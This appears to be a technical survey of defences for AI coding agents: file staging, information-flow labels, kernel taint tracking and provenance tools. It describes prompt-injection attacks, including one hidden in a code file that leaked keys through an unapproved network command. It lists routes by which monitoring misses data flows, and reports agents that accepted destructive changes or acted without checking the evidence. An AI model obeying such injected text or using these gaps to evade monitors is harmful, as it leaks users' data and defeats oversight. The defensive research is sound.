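The first part of the design is staging. When a command changes an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and makes the change there. It keeps a map in memory that shows whether each path now leads to a staged copy, an original file, or nothing because the agent deleted it. Later commands follow the map, so the agent can keep working with its changes while the user's original files stay as they were. YoloFS records each change to the map in a journal, with the path and what was there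 before. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself, because the kernel rejects commit requests from processes running inside YoloFS.

After each command, YoloFS adds a snapshot marker to the journal and gives the agent a list of the files that changed since the last marker. If a later command writes to a file that was already staged, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the older version. An agent that finds a mistake can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS then replays the relevant journal entries to rebuild the map as it was at that point. It keeps the abandoned entries, so the user can still see what the agent tried and undid.

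Undoing a command's changes restores the files but not the model's conversation. If the command printed a stranger's instructions, they can still influence the agent, so under the lattice model the conversation stays untrusted.

Staging can't undo a read, so the third part of the design controls access. The user can give each path one of five policies: allow, deny, read-only, ask every time, or ask only before writes. A folder's policy covers everything below it unless a more specific rule applies. When a command reaches a path with an "ask" policy, the kernel pauses it and the user gets a request showing the path, operation and program name. The user can decide for that request only or set a rule for future ones, and YoloFS denies access if no answer comes in time. In the earlier example of a build command with a hidden script, the request would be about the login key rather than the build.

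### What the YoloFS tests found

The researchers designed 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a formatting tool deleted documentation, and a packaging step deleted the source code. Some commands were short, readable scripts, and others were compiled programs supplied without source code. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for destructive changes.

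In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be part of deployment. YoloFS kept these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Gemini CLI let it happen in 9 and failed to run the command in the other 2. In all 11 tasks, Codex asked to run the command outside its sandbox. The researchers did not count this as a success, because the request gave no sign of the hidden damage and a user might well have agreed.

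The three accepted cases deserve similar caution. YoloFS shows the user which files changed, which is much better than showing only the command, but the study did not test whether real users would reject those changes. Someone who has read the agent's explanation that the deletion was expected might commit the changes anyway. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so one deleted file stood out more than it would among hundreds of legitimate changes.

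A second test measured how often each harness interrupted the user across 112 routine tasks. Each task involved a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

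YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code, and Codex did equally well with its own sandbox. The test program always chose "allow", and "don't ask again" where it could, so the figures show how many decisions each design requires but don't measure whether people would make them well. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

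### The missing link to a file's sources

YoloFS does not label content by origin. If Ana's agent worked on `summary.md` in a project where reads and writes need no approval, the journal would contain the following:

| Step | Journal entry |
|---|---|
| A command reads `notes.md` | none |
| The agent fetches the web page | none |
| A command writes `summary.md` | a new file at this path |
| The command ends | a snapshot marker |

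The journal records changes to files and rules, and accesses that YoloFS denied or asked the user about. It does not record reads that the rules already allow, so neither source of `summary.md` appears in it. If `notes.md` had an "ask" policy, the journal would record the read but would not link it to `summary.md`. When `summary.md` is committed to a shared folder, YoloFS does not compare the folder's audience with the people who may read the notes.

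Recording every read would be a start, and YoloFS could do this because all of a command's file operations already pass through it. But the content of `notes.md` may reach `summary.md` through two separate processes. The first reads the notes and passes the text to the harness, which sends it to a model on another company's servers. The model's reply then leads the second process to write `summary.md`. The two processes appear unrelated at the file system level because the conversation that connects them is in the harness.

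## How can a harness label what an agent reads and writes?

A harness can supply that missing link. In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels everything that enters the conversation and checks the labels before each tool call. The labels are simple to work out, but they only get stricter, so an agent can soon lose permission to do its job. Much of the later research tries to reduce this loss of permissions.

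### Labels on messages, results and stored data

FIDES is a planner, the part of the harness that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Each tool has a wrapper, a small program around it that labels data as the tool reads it, so the tool's results arrive with labels. For an email, the wrapper can use the sender and recipients as the reader set, although someone may have shared the email more widely.

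One result can carry several labels. In an email, the harness can trust a timestamp that the mail system generated but not the body, which a stranger may have written. A label on one part of a result also covers everything nested inside that part.

Every response from the model takes the label of the whole conversation. When the response is a tool call, FIDES labels the decision to make the call and each argument separately. In the simplest version of the planner, they all get the conversation's label.

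The harness then checks the call against the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues used three policies in their tests:

| The harness allows the call if | Tools with this policy |
|---|---|
| the decision to make it is trusted | create, delete or share a file; send money |
| the recipients may read the data, or the decision is trusted | append to a file; send an email |
| the recipients may read the data, and the decision is trusted | add people to a calendar event |

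In the session with Ana's notes and the web page, the request to write `summary.md` carries the label (Ana and Ben, untrusted). The first policy would apply to a `write_file` tool that creates a new file, so the harness would refuse the request. If the file already existed and only Ana and Ben could read it, the second policy would let the agent append its summary, provided the summary contained no link from an untrusted source. A link's address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

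When a call passes the check, the harness labels whatever the tool writes, using the same join that gave `summary.md` its label. To do this, it needs information on which stored items each tool may read and which it may write.

The check itself covers only the decision and the arguments, so it misses the labels of whatever the tool reads when it runs. Suppose the agent asks a tool to copy `notes.md` into a public folder. The arguments are two file names from Ana's request, both public and trusted, so the call passes. The copy then gets the correct label, but it is already in the public folder. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by having each tool declare in advance what it will read. The harness adds the labels of those inputs before deciding whether to allow the call. One of the paper's test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step,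 and the harness refuses the call before the tool reads anything.

The policies in the FIDES tests mainly guard against instructions from strangers. The first two accept any trusted decision, so they would have allowed the screenshot leaks. Only the third checks the reader set even when the decision is trusted.

FIDES also erases its labels when a run ends (*MemLineage*, 2026), so an agent that reads `summary.md` a week later would depend on a wrapper to label the file again.

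### Why the model's output takes every label

A compiler can see which variables a line of code uses, but nothing similar shows which messages a language model used. The model splits the conversation into tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token it produces, it combines information from the earlier ones through an operation called attention. One attention unit computes, for position $t$,

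$$\bar{o}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ carries information from position $i$ and the weights $a_{ti}$ add up to 1. The formula for the weights never gives exactly zero to a position within the unit's range, so each result contains at least a trace of everything in that range. A model has many such units, and later layers mix the results again.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is unsafe to drop the labels of inputs with tiny attention weights. If every attention route from an input to the output has zero weight, small changes to the input can't affect the output. A small weight doesn't guarantee this, because a model may give little attention to a piece of text that still decides its answer.

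Two other tests also fail. The first makes a tiny change to an input and measures how much the output's probability changes. That measurement contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to its answer. If Ana's notes make the model 99.9% sure that a client has not signed, the factor is 0.001, so the notes look irrelevant even though they determined the answer.

The second test removes an input and checks whether the answer changes. If the notes and the web page both give the launch date, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test counts neither as an influence.

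Without a reliable test for which inputs reached the output, the safe rule is to give the output the labels of every input. For a single query, this is usually right. Xu and colleagues found that in open-source programs that call language models, all but 12% to 14% of the inputs reached the output.

In an agent, however, a few needless labels can block a lot of work, because every label stays with the conversation once added. If the agent reads a web page in the first minute of a session, all its later decisions in that session are untrusted, even those unrelated to the page.

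### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

The main remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the conversation. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a way to do this called Dual LLM. In FIDES, when a tool returns a result with a stricter label than the conversation's, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the harness fills in the contents just before the tool runs.

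If the text needs processing, the planning model can send the variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The second model's answer goes into a new variable. With this design, the session that failed above would run as follows:

| Call | Where the result goes | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| read `notes.md` | the conversation | Ana, Ben; trusted |
| fetch the web page | variable 1 | everyone; untrusted |
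| have the second model summarise the notes and variable 1 | variable 2 | Ana, Ben; untrusted |
| write variable 2 to `summary.md` | the file | Ana, Ben; untrusted |

The file has the same label as before, which is correct because the web page still influenced the text. But the planning model never read the page, so its decision to write the file is trusted. The harness allows the call, and the agent can go on to other work. FIDES can hide confidential data in the same way, although in the tests it hid only untrusted data.

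The web page can still corrupt the second model's output, for example by causing it to write an empty or false summary. The planning model won't detect this, because it doesn't receive the summary either. The next reader's only warning is the untrusted label on `summary.md`.

Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what the text contains. For example, Ana may want a calendar event if the web page announces a meeting. The planning model can query the second model and receive only a yes or no. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, because the type limits how much information can get through. A yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among $k$ options at most $\log_2 k$ bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy might therefore accept one untrusted bit where it would refuse an untrusted paragraph. A malicious page can still cause a wrong answer. Repeated questions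 also let more information through, up to 20 bits for 20 yes-or-no questions, so a careful policy would limit their number.

If a short answer isn't enough, the planning model can inspect the whole variable, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), has a stricter design, in which a model writes a program for the task and an interpreter runs it and enforces the policies. Christodorescu and colleagues describe FIDES in the same way, except that its planner chooses one call at a time. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on tool results that arrive during the task. CaMeL would therefore work well for the four calls in the table, but not for a request to "do whatever `notes.md` says", because the model would have to write the program before the file was opened.

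### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated settings, 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. The attacker pursues each goal by hiding instructions in data the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no defences, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planning model sometimes inspected the hidden text. No attacks succeeded with the checks on.

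An ordinary agent with labels and checks but no variables also stopped every attack, so the security came from the checks. The variables helped the agent complete more of its tasks.

The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted three attacks as successful against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and ruled them out, because either the harness had blocked the call or the policy had allowed an action that leaked nothing. They also excluded attacks that changed only the agent's wording, such as a planted recommendation to visit a place. If an agent wrote such a recommendation to a file, it could mislead later readers.

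The result also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a source they had wrongly trusted. A company labelling its own data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack. "Labels only" means labels and policy checks without variables. The averages give the four settings equal weight.

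| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, labels only | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| o1, no defence | 70 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
| o1, labels only | 48 | 75 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 65 | 68 | 56 | 54 | 61 |

Labels and checks alone halved the number of completed tasks. Variables recovered some of the loss, and recovered more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which used them better. Kolluri and colleagues, citing both FIDES and CaMeL, put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They consider the two designs comparable but ran only FIDES, so their results don't show which completes more tasks.

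Many of the failures were cases the policy was designed to block. Some banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. In 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of workspace tasks, the right next step depended on data the agent had to look at first. Coding tasks probably resemble the banking tasks, since coding agents keep reading files to decide what to do next.

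Other failures occurred because the planning model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Hiding text can also lead a model to guess. One task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its size and changed the password without inspecting the description, which was hidden in a variable. The password change broke no policy because everything the agent had seen was trusted.

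### Counting the interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair to labels because it compares an agent that must never break a policy with one that can do anything unsupervised. In practice, many agents ask a person before any consequential action, but a harness with labels needs to ask only when a call fails its policy check.

Their 2026 study measures this in two ways. Let $v_i$ be the number of calls in task $i$ that need a person's approval. The first measure, called HITL load (for "human in the loop"), adds these up over the tasks the agent completes:

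$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \text{ completed}} v_i$$

The second, TCR@$k$, is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v_i \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

TCR@0 covers tasks completed without interruption. The study also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model has access to the labels and policies and must justify inspecting a variable. The model can also prompt the user to endorse the variable's contents.

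Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each of which requires a trusted decision. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten calls, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent only has to interrupt them once.

| Model and agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asks before every consequential action | 72% | 28% | 59.4 |
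| GPT-4o, labels only | 72% | 38% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 56% | 50% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 61% | 43% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5, asks before every consequential action | 72% | 35% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, labels only | 72% | 43% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 79% | 57% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 80% | 73% | 7.3 |

These AgentDojo results support the argument. Labels alone cut interruptions by about a third with GPT-4o and a fifth with GPT-5, without changing the completion rate. Prudentia with GPT-5 completed about as many tasks without approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. But with GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both autonomy measures, so the extra planning seems to need a stronger model. A low HITL load can be misleading because the measure excludes failed tasks. FIDES had a load of only 7.8 with GPT-4o partly because it completed fewer tasks.

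The extra planning also costs money. The researchers roughly estimate that, with GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much per task as the agent with labels only, but still less than seven US cents.

The measures assume that people approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones. A careless endorsement may do more damage than a careless approval, because the whole text then counts as trusted for the rest of the session. If Ana endorses a web page without noticing an instruction in it, the labels no longer protect her from that instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents could support some of these decisions, but warns that a signature shows where a text came from, not whether it is safe.

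Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Ordinary agents fell for 15% to 61% of the attacks, depending on the model and site. Prudentia fell for none and never needed an approval. The test was easy for Prudentia because the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planning model never had to read untrusted text.

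In the new study, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks without approvals, in line with the 2025 average. This isn't an independent replication of the FIDES results, because the two teams overlap. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) also uses FIDES as a baseline, but it tests how well FIDES tracks information rather than task completion.

### Getting past a blocked call

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a call fails because of its label, reading more data can't unblock it, even if that data comes from a better source. This is because joining another input's label can remove readers or trust but never restore them.

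The APPA harness responds to a refusal with a list of ways to proceed. One is to get approval for the exact call from a person, a fixed rule or a second model. Approval doesn't change the conversation's label, so the agent can't reuse the approval for another call.

A harness can also do the risky reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of the session. The branch picks up the taint and returns an answer in a fixed form. The harness then discards the branch, leaving the original conversation and its label unchanged. This resembles the second model in FIDES, except that the branch is a full agent and can use tools. Discarding the branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. A misled branch can also choose a false answer from those the form permits.

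APPA also handles tools that nobody has labelled yet. FIDES needs some label for every result, whereas APPA can mark a result's source as unknown and let the agent continue. If a later check depends on the missing label, a program registered by the administrator tries to work it out, and the check fails if the program can't. This makes it easier to introduce labels gradually, but the registered programs have to work out the labels correctly.

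In 1,320 test runs with its protections on, APPA completed 64% to 91% of tasks and no attack succeeded. The tests covered a published set of agent threats and a set of simulated company workflows, so the figures aren't comparable with those from AgentDojo.

### More precise labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the propagation of labels through language models an open problem. If each output takes the labels of all the inputs, every piece of data eventually has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Keeping data in variables only postpones this, because the planning model's outputs still take the labels of whatever it reads.

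Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those alone. In the earlier example where `summary.md` contained only a train timetable from the web, the harness could drop Ana's notes and repeat the query. The new text couldn't contain anything from the notes, so Carla could read it. The choice of which messages to drop might still reveal a little about the notes. The method also requires an extra query, and it doesn't help when the response draws on every message.

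Xu and colleagues instead estimate which inputs the model used. Their tool, Sightline, runs the recorded conversation through a model once and collects the attention weights. A classifier, trained on examples with known answers, then decides which inputs reached the output. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it should miss at most 1% of real flows. In tests on programs it had not seen, it missed about 1% and removed 44% to 66% of needless labels. Sightline can use an open model as a stand-in for closed models, whose attention weights aren't available.

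In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the needless labels and let no attack through. But the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can deliberately write text that doesn't. Small error rates also add up. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 real flows would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and a single miss could mark Ana's private notes as public. That risk may be acceptable when the aim is to spare users some approval requests, but not when the labels decide what an agent may publish.

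*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels. Each output would carry an estimate of how much information it contains about each labelled source. The paper also suggests removing or altering inputs and measuring how the agent's actions change, or tracing the influence of inputs inside the model. It presents all three as research directions.

A graded label for `summary.md` might show that it contains a lot of information from `notes.md` and very little from the web page. Someone investigating a leak could use such labels to decide which of a thousand files to open first.

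They would be much less useful for blocking, because the amount of information is a poor guide to the harm. Whether a client has signed is a single bit, and a random 16-character password contains only about 105 bits, less than many harmless paragraphs. A limit that protected either one would have to be close to zero, which would make it an ordinary yes-or-no label. The proposal to remove or alter inputs also has the same problems that Xu and colleagues found with confident answers and duplicated text.

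### Shell commands and scripts

These methods all assume that the harness knows what each tool reads and writes. Christodorescu and colleagues note that FIDES and CaMeL depend on tools with clearly defined behavior. A tool that reads one named file meets this condition, but a shell doesn't, because it can run any program.

Suppose Ana starts a new session and asks the agent to run `make-summary`, a script that reads `notes.md` and writes `summary.md` without printing anything. The harness receives one call with one argument, the command, which is public and trusted because it came from Ana. If the harness doesn't account for the files the script reads, it will treat the output as public and trusted too. It may not label `summary.md` at all, because nothing in the conversation shows that the file exists.

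The harness could instead assume that the script read every file Ana's account can open. The reader set would then be the intersection of all those files' reader sets, which is probably just Ana. Ben would lose access to a summary of notes he is allowed to read. The harness would also have to put this label on every file the script might have changed.

A sandbox makes this assumption more practical. If the script can open only the project folder, the harness needs to join only the labels of the files in that folder. This works well when the same people are allowed to read everything in the folder, but badly when the sandbox lets commands read most of the files on the computer.

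Shell commands can hide sinks as well as sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers but not for a common network-testing command. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys. A policy for the whole shell tool can't distinguish this command from a harmless one.

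Giving the agent only narrow tools would make its reads and writes visible again, but would also rule out much of what coding agents do, such as running builds and tests. To label the output of `make-summary` correctly, the harness needs a list of the files the script opened. The operating system can supply this list because the script must make a system call to open each file.

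## How can the operating system trace files back to an agent?

The kernel, the core of the operating system, opens every file that Ana's `make-summary` script requests, so software in the kernel can follow data from file to file after the harness can no longer track it. Researchers have been building such systems for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups adapted them to AI agents. Their tools can show that an agent influenced a file, but are less able to show which of the agent's sources influenced it.

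### Operating systems with built-in labels

Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues (2005), in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, describe a prototype whose kernel keeps two labels for every process. The send label $P_S$ of a process $P$ covers everything that has reached it so far, and the receive label $P_R$ limits what it will accept. Leaving aside some refinements, $P$ may send a message to $Q$ if $P_S \sqsubseteq Q_R$. When the message arrives, the kernel sets

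$$Q_S \leftarrow Q_S \sqcup P_S$$

This applies Denning's join to running programs, even those whose developers never thought about labels. Any process can create a new category of secret data and declassify data in that category, so applications don't need an administrator to write their policies.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) uses a virus scanner as its main example. Like a coding agent, the scanner has to read private files and starts a wide variety of helper programs, and few users could check its 40,000 lines of code. In the HiStar operating system, the scanner becomes tainted when it reads the user's files, and the kernel then stops it and its helpers from passing anything to the network. Only a 110-line program called `wrap` can remove the taint and report the result to the user, so the user has to trust `wrap` and the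 kernel but not the scanner. A tainted program can still leak a little through side effects, such as how heavily it uses the processor.

Asbestos and HiStar are whole new operating systems, which few people would install just to run an agent. Flume, described in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007), brought similar labels to ordinary Linux. A program under Flume's control must send most of its system calls to a separate program, which checks the labels and carries out the calls they allow.

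The researchers adapted a wiki to Flume by changing about 1,000 of its 91,000 lines and adding a security module of about 1,000 lines. The wiki then handled 43% fewer page views per second and 34% fewer edits. Flume also forbids the programs it controls from starting others in the usual Unix way. A typical software build starts many programs that way, so it would need changes too.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which records information flows on a Linux machine without blocking them. CamFlow builds a graph of the exchanges between processes, files and network connections. Whenever information enters one of these, CamFlow adds a new version of it to the graph, which preserves the order of events. If a program reads `notes.md`, writes `summary.md` and then reads a payroll file, the graph links the summary to the version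 of the program that had read only the notes.

CamFlow can't track what happens to data inside a program, so it links each output to everything the program has read so far. Harnesses over-approximate in the same way for a model's conversation. Recording the whole machine slowed a build of the Linux kernel by 2% and a simulated mail server by 11%, and it cut the speed of one database operation by 22%.

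The larger obstacle was maintenance. CamFlow changed 9 of the kernel's existing files, while an earlier system called PASS changed 87. Some of CamFlow's researchers had also worked on PASS. They spent more than two years on its second version, and about a third of that time went to moving it to a newer kernel.

### Small programs inside the kernel

The tools for agents avoid most of this work by using eBPF, which, according to *eBPF Documentation*, extends a running kernel without changing its source code or adding kernel modules. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that each eBPF program runs at a designated hook. A hook is a point in the kernel's work, such as the start of a process or the end of a read, and the kernel runs the program each time it reaches that point.

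A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine, so a verifier checks each one before it runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checks the program's structure and rejects the program if, for example, some instructions are unreachable. It then simulates every path through the program and tracks what each register and the stack contain.

An eBPF program can keep data between events in tables called maps, and it can send records to an ordinary program for storage and analysis. Marks in these maps are much safer than a transcript or a `user` attribute because an agent running under Ana's account can't edit them, though an agent with administrator rights might be able to.

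### The rules in Agent-Warden

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use eBPF to mark every process and file that an agent may have influenced. The mark is a single bit, and it spreads by four rules:

| Event | What receives the mark |
|---|---|
| a marked process starts another process | the new process |
| a marked process writes to a file | the file's inode |
| a process reads from a marked file | the process that reads |
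| a marked process exits | its parent process |

Agent-Warden applies a rule only after the operation has succeeded, so a write that the kernel refuses leaves no mark.

To state the rules as one equation, the researchers list all processes and files in a row vector $\tau$, with 1 for marked and 0 for unmarked. Each event becomes a matrix $C$. If information moves from item $i$ to item $j$, the matrix has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$, and zeros everywhere else. The update is

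$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and $\lor$ combines two vectors entry by entry with "or". The product has a 1 for item $j$ only if item $i$ already has the mark. The $\lor$ keeps all earlier marks. Agent-Warden never builds these matrices, because each event changes at most one entry.

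Suppose Ana's agent writes `summary.md`, someone renames the file, and a reporting program on the same machine later reads it. The vector needs three entries, one each for the agent, the file and the reporting program.

| Event | Agent | File | Reporting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the agent writes the file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| someone renames the file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the reporting program reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 |

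For the write, $C$ has its 1 in row 1, column 2, so

$$(1,0,0) \lor \big((1,0,0) \otimes C\big) = (1,0,0) \lor (0,1,0) = (1,1,0)$$

The rename changes nothing because the mark is on the inode, not the name. The read moves information from the file to the reporting program, so the 1 is in row 2, column 3, and the vector becomes $(1,1,1)$. If the program had read the file before the agent wrote to it, the program would have stayed unmarked.

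A local copy of `summary.md` has its own inode, so it doesn't share the original's mark. It gets its own mark because the copying program is marked when it reads the original, and the new file is marked when that program writes to it. This also works for a program that translates, compresses or encrypts the file, since the rules ignore the content. A possible exception is a Linux system call that copies data between files inside the kernel, without a separate read and write. None of the four rules includes it, so a copy made that way could lack a mark unless Agent-Warden also has a hook for that call.

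### Following the notes instead of the agent

The mark on `summary.md` shows that an agent was involved, but not that `notes.md` was, because the agent is marked from the start and reading the notes doesn't change the vector. Pasquier and colleagues distinguish between finding out where data has gone, which requires recording every flow out of the object of interest, and finding out where it came from, which requires recording every flow in. Agent-Warden follows flows out of the agent, whereas Ana needs to follow flows out of her notes.

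The same equation could do this if the initial mark were on `notes.md`. Cui and colleagues didn't test this variant, but the rules show how it would work. Suppose the harness runs one command to print the notes and, after the model replies, another to write the summary:

| Event | `notes.md` | First command | Harness | Second command | `summary.md` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
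| the first command reads the notes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the first command exits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the harness starts the second command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the second command writes the summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

YoloFS could not connect these two commands, but Agent-Warden's exit rule does so without access to the conversation. The rule treats whatever influenced a command as having also influenced the process that started it. If each sensitive file had its own mark, the kernel could list which ones might have influenced `summary.md`. CamFlow already supports something similar, since its kernel objects can hold any number of taints, each a 64-bit number.

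The four rules cause heavy over-tainting. Once the harness has the mark, every file it or its commands write gets the mark too, including files for unrelated conversations. Restarting the harness might not help, because on exit the old harness passes its mark to the terminal Ana started it from, and the next harness she starts there inherits it. None of the rules removes a mark from a running process.

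Programs that read many files make this worse. If a backup program reads a marked file in the first minute of its run, everything it writes after that gets the mark, including copies of photographs that no agent has touched.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can mark a parent that never used its child's output. They also note that if the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to a system process such as `systemd`, which starts many Linux background services. Taken literally, the rules would then mark every service that process started afterwards. The paper doesn't measure how many unnecessary marks build up on a real machine.

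### Tests and missed routes

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on one predefined scenario. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script, which the agent had not started, later read the file and wrote to a log. Agent-Warden linked the agent to the log. For comparison, they also ran Langfuse, which records the events that an agent application reports about itself. Its trace stopped before the monitoring script, because nobody had set that script up to report to Langfuse.

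The researchers repeated the scenario 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two methods of storing the marks, and got the expected graph in all 120 runs. One method stores marks in a table under each process's number. The other attaches them to the kernel's own objects for processes and inodes, so a mark disappears with its object and can't pass to a later process that gets the same number.

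These results show that the implementation follows its rules reliably. But the researchers built the scenario to produce exactly the events the rules cover, so the results don't measure how often the rules work for real agents.

The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5% over 90 rounds of a synthetic workload that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. On an ARM processor, both versions added 3.5%. On an x86 processor, they added 0.2% and 1.1%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points, so the true slowdown there may be close to zero.

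Agent-Warden misses data that programs access through memory-mapped files or io_uring. When a program maps a file into its memory, it can use the contents with ordinary instructions, without making a system call for each read or write. With io_uring, a Linux feature, a program places file requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel. Both are ordinary ways to make file access faster, so a program doesn't need to be malicious to use them.

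CamFlow handles mapped files by assuming that anything that enters or leaves the process also enters or leaves the shared memory. This catches more flows but also adds needless links. Agent-Warden also doesn't yet track pipes, network connections or memory shared between processes. The exit rule covers part of this gap, because a short-lived command often sends its output to its parent through a pipe, but it doesn't help when two long-running programs exchange data over a local connection.

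Marks can also disappear, because Agent-Warden attaches them to inode objects in memory. The kernel may drop an inode object when memory runs short, and a restart removes all marks. `summary.md` would then look like a file that no agent had touched, and the next program to read it would stay unmarked. In the test, the monitoring script read the file tens of seconds after the agent finished its main work, but a real summary might sit in a folder for months. HiStar avoids this problem by restoring the whole system, including labels, from a snapshot on disk when the machine starts. Flume keeps its file labels in extended attributes, an option that Cui and colleagues leave for future work.

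### Linking a file to a model query

Suppose Ana has kept one harness open for a week and made 50 requests. Agent-Warden can trace `summary.md` to that harness, but not to the request that produced it. To find the request, a tool also needs the traffic between the harness and the model.

That traffic is encrypted on the network, but the harness has the plain text before it encrypts a query and after it decrypts the reply. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, attach eBPF programs to the encryption library at those two points. They use other eBPF programs to record what the harness and its child processes do on the machine, and then match the two records afterwards using three clues:

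- **The process tree.** The process that acted must descend from the agent.
- **Time.** The action should come soon after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply should reappear in the system call.

If the model outputs a request to write `summary.md` and a child process of the harness opens a file of that name 200 milliseconds later, the request probably caused the open. After requests and file events are matched, a second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

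In one test, an agent was building a software project when hidden text on a web page led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. Across three programming tasks, each run three times, AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

The matching works less well for files that outlive the session. AgentSight's kernel filter discards events from processes outside the agent's process tree, so it has no record of the nightly reporting program that reads `summary.md`. Matching is also harder when a script runs for ten minutes, because the time window closes before it writes the file. The process tree still links the script to the harness, but may not show which of several recent queries started it.

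### How AgentLoupe carries the link

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a number to the data itself instead of matching afterwards. It also captures text at the encryption library. When an eBPF program recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives the thread that sent the prompt a new chain number. Processes started from that thread inherit the number, and when one of them writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number for the file's inode. A process that later opens or runs the file receives the number too, even if it doesn't descend from the agent. Network connections on the machine can carry the number in the same way.

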